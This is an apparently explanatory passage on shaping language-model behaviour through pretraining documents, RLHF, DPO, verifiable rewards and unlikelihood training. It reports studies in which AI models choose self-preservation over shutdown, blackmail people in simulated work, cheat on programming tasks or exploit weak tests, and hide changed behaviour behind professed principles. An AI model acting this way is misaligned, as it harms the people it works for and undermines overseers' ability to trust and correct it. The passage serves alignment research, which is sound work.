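The most expensive approach is to add new text to pretraining or midtraining, before developers train the model on example answers. Developers use language models to write large numbers of articles, stories and reports for this purpose. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

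Text about AI systems, including stories, could shape how an assistant behaves if the assistant grows out of characters in its training text. The persona selection model, which *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) summarises, is one explanation of how this happens. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of character, and post-training then selects one and refines it into the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of two assistants that corresponds to acting as an assistant. When steered in the same direction, the base models tended to speak as helpful kinds of people when completing sentences such as "My job is to".

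Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wrote 4,174 questions that each offered an AI a good and a bad course of action. In one, the AI can make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The bad option always had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and thousands more in which it chooses badly. They held back the other questions to test whether any effect extended to them. The documents made up about 1% of the training text.

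| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered text contained almost no examples of AI in a difficult situation, while the added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The benefit remained after further training on demonstrations and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary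 text. The first model's average score on seven tests of general ability was four percentage points lower.

Developers could use this method without pretraining a new model. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout training.

The test questions may make the effect look larger than it would be in practice. Each question had two options and no follow-up, and even the held-out questions posed the same kind of dilemma as the documents. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from this similarity.

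Anthropic's documents were less like its tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who act well. None of these texts were about blackmail. Many of the stories showed ordinary difficult conversations and described how the character thought them through. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a single test, so they cannot be compared with the averages for the demonstrations.

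A related experiment suggests that documents can affect how a model generalizes from demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The statements fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each copy extended to new subjects.

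Li and colleagues then wrote a specification for how an AI should think about being replaced. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. In tests like Anthropic's, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced misbehaviour only to 48% and 14%, respectively. The documents helped less as the fine-tuning data grew, and with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without them.

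### Why OpenAI found much less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of Tice and colleagues' method on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, using both demonstrations and rewards for correct answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

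On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples did about equally well on most measures, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The good examples helped in a blackmail scenario, while the bad ones led to better behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents, for instance on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

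Simple imitation of the AI characters in the training text doesn't easily explain these results. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about failures, whether or not the AI in them gives in to temptation, may make those failures more prominent to the model and so make good behaviour easier to learn later. Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that, after post-training, their model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

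The studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI in dilemmas like the test questions | Demonstrations and preferences, with safety examples | Two-option questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AI | General chat examples; in some runs, rewards for harmlessness | Simulated work with a chance to do harm |
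| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons behind it | Demonstrations of the spec | Simulated work with a chance to do harm |
| OpenAI | The documents from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning and coding, with no safety examples | Two-option questions, chats and simulated work |

The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason, since Li and colleagues got their result with 41 million tokens of documents, far fewer than OpenAI used. The kind of document may matter more. OpenAI trained on invented scenarios, while the Anthropic studies used texts that explained a set of principles and named the model they applied to. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. General stories about AI may therefore influence an assistant less than text about that assistant.

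The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefit of their documents lasted through reward training, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI rewarded correct answers. No study in the table tested the same documents with both kinds of reward, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the rewards.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these explanations in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the two methods conflicted, the largest model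 followed the charter 90% of the time, much as we would expect from the cheese experiment.

The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell from 90% to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and still said it preferred rules to profit, so questioning it would not have revealed the change. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, replacing the examples with reward training reduced the effect of the documents from 34% to 8%, even though the rewards favoured neither the charter nor profit.

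Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%. The effect was weaker when the documents only described the rules and contained no examples of an AI following them. Their main setting is simple and artificial, and they ran most conditions only once. Still, the results agree with OpenAI's finding that later training can overwhelm what a model has learned from documents. Google DeepMind's researchers found that demonstrations improved behaviour on all their safety tests. Documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks in which midtraining often damaged the model's general abilities.

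Documents are therefore best used to strengthen good demonstrations and rewards. They can influence what a model learns from ambiguous training, but they give little protection against later training that rewards different behavior. A developer who uses them should repeat the safety tests after all training is finished, on tasks that resemble the model's actual work.

### The judgment behind the choice of text

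The objection at the start of the section is partly right, because much of the gap between likelihood and desirability comes from the data. Tice and colleagues kept the loss function the same, changed about 1% of the training text, and reduced bad choices on their questions from 45% to 9%.

But something other than likelihood had to determine which text was better. Tice and colleagues asked for documents in which the AI chose well. At Anthropic, people wrote a constitution, and a model used it to rewrite responses. Even the two-token openings came from a search that favoured openings after which a model's sampled answers agreed with one another.

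*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reward training, makes the connection exact. Let μ(x) be how often a candidate text x turns up and R(x) the reward for it. Reward-weighted fine-tuning maximises

Σₓ μ(x) R(x) log p(x)

If every text the developer keeps has a reward of 1 and every discarded text has a reward of 0, this objective is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the kept texts. The model that maximises it gives each text a probability proportional to μ(x)R(x). Selecting demonstrations is thus a way of giving rewards without writing down numbers.

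A model trained on selected text can be no better than the selection. Suppose a developer draws 100 continuations in the proportions of the earlier bleach example and gets 20 copies of the warning, 30 of the bad advice and 50 of the other two texts. A judge keeps all the warnings, lets 3 pieces of bad advice through by mistake and discards the rest. A model that fits the kept texts perfectly will give bad advice 13% of the time, and training it for longer on those 23 texts will not help. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected transcripts with the preference model they used for reward training. This selection worked even less well than the filter that had reached 15%, which they attribute to the preference model being poor at identifying good behaviour in such dilemmas.

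Keeping some texts and discarding others also loses information, because it treats all the kept texts as equally good. Askell and colleagues compared training models to imitate good examples with training them to score the better of two texts higher. When the data only separated right from wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two methods usually did about equally well. When the data ranked texts by degrees of quality, as with summaries, learning from comparisons did much better. They measured how well models recognised the better text, which is easier than writing it. Even so, knowing which of two acceptable answers is better gives a developer information that demonstrations leave out.

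## Adding a reward to the likelihood

A developer may want a model to know that many people think bleach and vinegar clean well together, without recommending the mixture as often as those people do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) similarly argues that a model should be aware of a misconception half of all people believe, but should not state it as true in half of its answers about it. Selected demonstrations help, but they may not contain the mistakes the model would make in its own writing.

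In reward training, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores come from people's judgments, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Likelihood still matters because a penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from.

### From comparisons to rewards

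The procedure starts with a reference model, usually a base model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Developers sample two or more answers to each prompt and ask people which is best. Comparisons are easier to use than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10, but two good raters would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

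Reward training can involve millions of answers, far more than people can judge, so developers train a second network to predict people's choices. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces one number for a whole answer. The most common way to relate the numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people choose x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

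Suppose a reward model gives the four bleach answers rewards of +2 for A (the warning), −3 for B (the bad advice), −1 for C (another question) and +1 for D (the warning in broken English). It then predicts that people would choose A over D 73% of the time, over C 95% of the time and over B 99.3% of the time.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to people's choices. This is a likelihood loss like the one in pretraining, but the data are judgments of texts, not the texts themselves. When a person picks A, a reward model that rates A and B equally has a loss of 0.69 nats, while one with the rewards above has a loss of 0.007 nats. Because the reward depends on the whole answer, changing "Never" to "Always" can reduce it by several points, even if the change lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.69 nats.

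Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's texts.

### The objective and its optimum

Write p(x) for the probability of an answer under the reference model and q(x) for its probability under the model in training. Training aims to maximise

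Σₓ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Written out, the objective is the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x) + β log p(x) − β log q(x)

The middle term is the answer's log-likelihood under the reference model. As Korbak explains, it rewards fluent text, while the last term rewards variety.

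The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. Pretraining averages over the texts in the data, so a model that gives zero probability to any of them has an infinite loss. Reward training averages over the texts the model writes, so the penalty can be small when the model stops giving a bad answer, but is large when it writes something very improbable under the reference model. A model that never gave answer B, but kept the other three in their original proportions, would have a divergence of only 0.36 nats, compared with 46 nats for a model that always wrote the same piece of gibberish with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰.

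Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which model maximises the objective. Define

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log [q\*(x)/p(x)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p(x) and leaves

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*)

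Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore q\*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. The table applies this to the bleach answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 1, rewards negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | +2 | 0.20 | 0.857 | 0.339 | 0.004 |
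| B, bad advice | −3 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
| C, another question | −1 | 0.48 | 0.102 | 0.446 | 0.177 |
| D, broken English | +1 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

With β at 1, the model gives the warning 86% of the time and the bad advice less than 1% of the time. Always giving the warning would raise the average reward from 1.62 to 2, but the divergence would grow from 1.07 to 1.61 nats and the objective would fall from 0.54 to 0.39. With β at 5, the model stays so close to the reference model that it still gives C most often, 45% of the time, and B 19% of the time. So a strong penalty preserves the reference model's bad advice as well as its grammar. No value of β is right in general, because multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five.

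Answer D has a higher reward than C, but with β at 1 it is still only a third as probable, because it was so improbable before the reward was added. The likelihood term keeps the language fluent, and the reward determines which of the fluent answers becomes common. If somebody reverses the rewards by mistake, as in the last column, the penalty does not correct the error, and the model gives the bad advice 82% of the time, in good English.

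Removing the penalty would not be a solution, even with a perfect reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the best model would then put all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tied. A story-writing model would keep producing the same story. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

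Developers can't calculate q\* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Instead, they train the model towards it using sampled answers. In the basic method in Welleck's lecture, the model writes an answer, and training changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the average reward. The reference model's average reward on the bleach question is −0.96, so training at first raises the probability of A and D, lowers that of B and hardly changes that of C, whose reward is close to average. As the answers improve, the average rises and C's reward falls below it. Updates from a few samples are noisy, so a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the model.

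### The reward as evidence

The formula for q\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence and rescaling the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and q\* as the posterior, or updated belief.

Filtering the reference model's answers gives the same result. Suppose a judge keeps every A, 37% of the Ds, 5% of the Cs and 0.7% of the Bs, which are rates proportional to exp(r). Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would keep about 233, and 200 of them would be warnings. That is 86%, the same as in the table for β = 1. Reward training thus teaches a model to write directly what a developer could otherwise get by sampling many answers and discarding most of them.

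In this interpretation, β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a weak penalty amounts to updating the model as if the reward were close to absolute truth, while a strong one allows only a modest update. The interpretation also distinguishes defining the wrong target, for example by using a bad reward, from failing to reach the target in training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to models that act in several steps, and notes that the proof is the standard one used in variational inference, a family of methods for approximating a Bayesian posterior.

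The mathematics describes the ideal result better than it describes training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Nor does it help much in choosing settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but didn't improve the quality that the score was supposed to measure.

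### Summaries that copied, and a reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to apply the whole procedure to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, the model wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, which had to be cheerful in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. People hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four continuations. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty on two million generated texts.

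OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that five thousand comparisons were enough for both tasks. Labellers preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The researchers also trained a model with an automatic reward from a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time.

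When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the automatic reward without a penalty, one continuation of a sentence about a woman's love for a man began "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had been trained on real reviews, so its scores were a poor guide to the quality of text like this.

The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For these, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons and kept collecting them during training, so that the reward model would also learn from the new model's texts. The table shows the results.

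| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| The same for GPT-2 with no further training | 6 | 6 |
| The same for GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 8 | 19 |
| Labellers preferred it to a human's summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

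The model had learned to copy selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hello". Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but they had no instruction to reject copying.

That doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copies to summaries written by people. The researchers disagreed with the labellers and found that the human summaries were accurate and captured the message better. OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies the source takes little time. The task was also ambiguous. When two labellers each chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Two of the researchers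 agreed 61% of the time.

Likelihood training alone had produced summaries that sounded human but were often false, while the reward alone had produced accurate text that copied too much to be much of a summary. Applying the reward to a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries reduced the copying to 6% for Reddit posts and 30% for news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate.

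While training a model to write cheerful text, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a code change, which produced a much worse model. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training lowered the reward while keeping the model close to natural language, as in the last column of the bleach table.

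The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would let any labeller stop a faulty run.

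### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to turn GPT-3 into a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a test of identifying harmful text. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's models. The work had three steps.

First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations the contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, they trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model on another 31,000 prompts using PPO, with a KL penalty at every token.

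This training lowered scores on some public language tests. To limit the drop, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that raised the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text. InstructGPT's final training therefore used likelihood twice, once in the penalty and once directly.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Both models had 175 billion parameters, but labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model had only 1.3 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but their scores on tests of social bias, including CrowS-Pairs, did not improve significantly.

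The 85% figure measures the combined effect of all three steps, so it doesn't show how much the reward added to the demonstrations. But labellers rated the model with reward training above the one fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and rated that one above GPT-3 with a prompt. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the others did, so the model had not just learned the habits of a particular 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues still say that it reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not human values in general.

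### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Rewards can also help with a problem that would remain even if every training text were perfect. During likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the training text that precedes it. If it gives a high probability to the wrong word, training lowers that probability, but the model still predicts the next token from the correct text. When the model generates text itself, it has to continue from whatever it has written, including any mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch exposure bias.

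Welleck gives the example of a model that starts a solution by writing "2 + 3 = 23". Correct solutions contain no such line, so a model trained only on them never learns what to do next. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that demonstrations implicitly teach a model that all earlier steps are correct. The problem can be worse when a model uses tools, because one wrong action at the start can lead to a series of others, as *GRAFT* (2026) explains.

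*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much harm this could do. If a model's average error per token is ε when it continues human text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the total error in the best case and quadruples it in the worst. The paper tests this on passages of up to 512 tokens written by a small GPT-2. It measures the errors against another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stands in for the true distribution.

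The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than the same model would have made if errors had not accumulated, and random sampling produced 39% more. Perplexity doesn't capture this, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token after human-written text.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found a smaller effect. In its experiments, the mismatch lowered quality somewhat, but the loss did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and the models could often recover from a bad beginning. These experiments and those of Arora and colleagues used small models and fairly short texts, so they don't show how serious the problem is in a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

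In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions from larger models. Its predictions after its own text differed from its predictions after the larger models' text, and the difference grew as the reasoning got longer. They also found that when a larger model corrected the small model's writing, it gave poor guidance once the reasoning contained serious mistakes, so they went back to the last sound step and let the larger model continue from there. This improved results by about 3% on average.

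An older remedy mixes the model's own words into the training text while keeping the original word as the correct answer. Ranzato and colleagues show that this can teach the model to repeat words. If the original sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the correct fifth word is still "walk", so training teaches the model to write "walk" again.

A reward for the whole answer avoids the problem, because it doesn't require the model's text to match an original word by word. During training, the model continues from its own mistakes, and answers that recover from them get higher rewards than answers that don't. Ranzato and colleagues used this approach for summaries, translations and image captions, rewarding overlap with a human text. Even with greedy decoding, their model scored higher than one trained on likelihood alone that used the slower beam search.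 But the scores also measured overlap with a human text, so they don't show that readers would have preferred the new texts.

Reward training still depends on likelihood training for its starting point. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and a model that chose words at random would almost never write one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a model trained on likelihood and gradually trained it on its own predictions.

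### Preferences without a separate reward model

RLHF is complicated, because developers have to train a reward model and then keep sampling from the language model as it changes. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the formula for q\* in reverse. If q is the best model for some reward, that reward must be

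r(x) = β log [q(x)/p(x)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β log [q(w)/p(w)] − β log [q(l)/p(l)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The updates are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

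DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but its loss depends on how the two answers' probabilities compare, not on how high either one is. Suppose people compared only the bleach answers A and C, and chose A 95% of the time, as the rewards predict. With β at 1, both models on the right of the table have the lowest possible loss on these comparisons.

| Answer | Reference model | Intended result | Another result with the same loss |
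|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | 0.20 | 0.857 | 0.100 |
| B, bad advice | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.868 |
| C, another question | 0.48 | 0.102 | 0.012 |
| D, broken English | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

In the last column, the preferred answer is half as probable as it was, and the rejected answer has fallen much further. The probability they lost has gone to the bad advice, which appeared in no comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that the data provide no preference signal for an answer that never appears in a pair. Training on fresh samples would correct this, because the model would start writing B often and B would get a low reward.

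Something like this happens in real models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

They then used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The loss improved as intended, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

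Displacement isn't always harmful, because the probability may go to an equally good answer in slightly different words. Razin and colleagues traced the harmful cases to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly. For example, lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of a similar refusal. They developed a score for this similarity and removed the pairs that scored highest, which prevented the fall in refusals. Removing these pairs worked better than adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred answers.

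*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of the preferred answers also fell on prompts outside the training data. It notes that common preference datasets are likely to contain pairs of similar answers, because their makers often collect several models' answers to the same prompt. Developers who use DPO should therefore track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss, and read some of the trained model's answers.

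### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a model of people's preferences because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective from RLHF, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with the program that checks the answer. Training on such rewards improved results on school mathematics problems without lowering performance on other tasks.

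*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes checks that can compare the answer with a known solution, run a program's unit tests or confirm that the output has the right format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes verifying formal proofs with software such as Lean and checking whether a game was won or lost.

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the formula for q\* multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time. The best model, q\*, solves it 40% of the time with β at 1, and 97% of the time with β at 0.2. The reward doesn't change the relative probability of two correct solutions, even if one is clear and the other reaches the right number by luck. If the reference model never solves the problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

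*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that the main advantage of checking answers over RLHF is that it avoids reward-model errors. The remaining risk it identifies is that a model finds incorrect answers that pass the check, for instance by exploiting weak unit tests. Even a perfect check can measure too little. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an answer doesn't settle what to reward, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

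### Where the judgments come from in 2026

Developers still have people compare answers, especially when the goal is for others to find them helpful. For mathematics and code, they can also base rewards on tests and answer keys. A question like the one about bleach falls between these cases because it has a right answer, but people can word it in many ways.

For such questions, developers increasingly use rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should contain. A language model checks an answer against each item, and the developer combines the results into one reward. A rubric for the bleach question might require the answer to say no, mention poisonous gas and suggest a safer way to clean the bath. Answer A would satisfy the first two items, and Answer B would satisfy none.

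*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work of this kind. In some studies experts write the rubrics, and in another the researchers compile them from web pages. One study used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. In mathematics, they can penalise a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps, which a check of the final answer would accept.

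Written principles are more general than rubrics because they apply to many questions. A model can use them to compare two answers, and the developer can then train on its choices as if they were a person's. Claude's constitution is one such set. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that this was its first model to criticise a rule in the constitution, one that requires the model to obey certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical.

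When a model does the judging, people still write the principles and approve the rubrics. The model can apply these to far more answers than people could read. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the judge. A judge that had learned the popular belief about bleach and vinegar could give answer B a high reward.

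## Judging text during pretraining

Reward training usually starts after a model has spent almost all of its training imitating the corpus. A developer can introduce judgments earlier by scoring the pretraining text and using the scores to change what the model learns from each passage. The model still trains on bad text, but it doesn't learn to write that way by default.

The main reason to judge text during pretraining is that habits learned then are hard to remove later. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that large models resist forgetting their training data, and that larger models resist more. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary pretraining and then safety training, the model complied with few harmful requests, but fine-tuning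 it on harmless school mathematics nearly quadrupled its rate of compliance with them, to 38.8%.

Filtering also acts early, but a model trained only on polite documents gets no practice in producing a good continuation after an insult or a page of conspiracy theories. The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues supports this concern.

### Lowering the probability of unwanted tokens

One way to add a judgment to likelihood training is to specify which tokens the model should not predict. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, do this with a set C of unwanted tokens at each position. The loss is

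loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − α Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

The left-hand term is the ordinary likelihood loss. The right-hand term penalises the model for giving probability to unwanted tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, an unwanted token adds 2.3 nats to the loss at a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 nats at a probability of 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the unwanted tokens that the model is most likely to write.

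Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition. In one version, C contained every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one, so no labeling was needed. In another, the model generated 100 tokens and the penalty applied to those in a repeated phrase. They trained a 16-layer network on 100 million words of Wikipedia, then measured the share of four-word sequences in its continuations that were repeats.

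| Training | Perplexity | Repeats with greedy decoding | Repeats with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 25.64 | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Penalty on earlier tokens | 26.91 | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Penalty on repeats in the model's own text | 25.42 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The figure for human text was 0.6%. The models in the first and third rows have almost the same perplexity, but with beam search, one repeated itself 27 times as often as the other. A developer comparing them by likelihood would have missed this difference.

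Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the likelihood-only model 82% of the time when both used beam search. When the likelihood-only model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the penalised model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers, however, chose the penalised model 83% of the time in the same comparison. A better decoding method can therefore solve part of the problem without retraining.

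The penalty specifies what to avoid but not what to write instead. Welleck and colleagues show that, when α is 1 and an unwanted token has a probability above one half, training raises the probability of every other token. This is usually harmless for repetition, because most alternatives are better than another copy of the same phrase. But lowering the probability of "vinegar" after "You can mix bleach with" might raise that of "ammonia". Direct preference optimisation has a similar weakness, because the probability it takes from a rejected answer can go to something worse.

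### Marking each sentence as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of using judgments throughout pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The study had three separate goals, each with an automatic scorer.

| Goal | Training text | What lowers a segment's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive language | 1.95 million documents | A classifier's estimate that a sentence is toxic |
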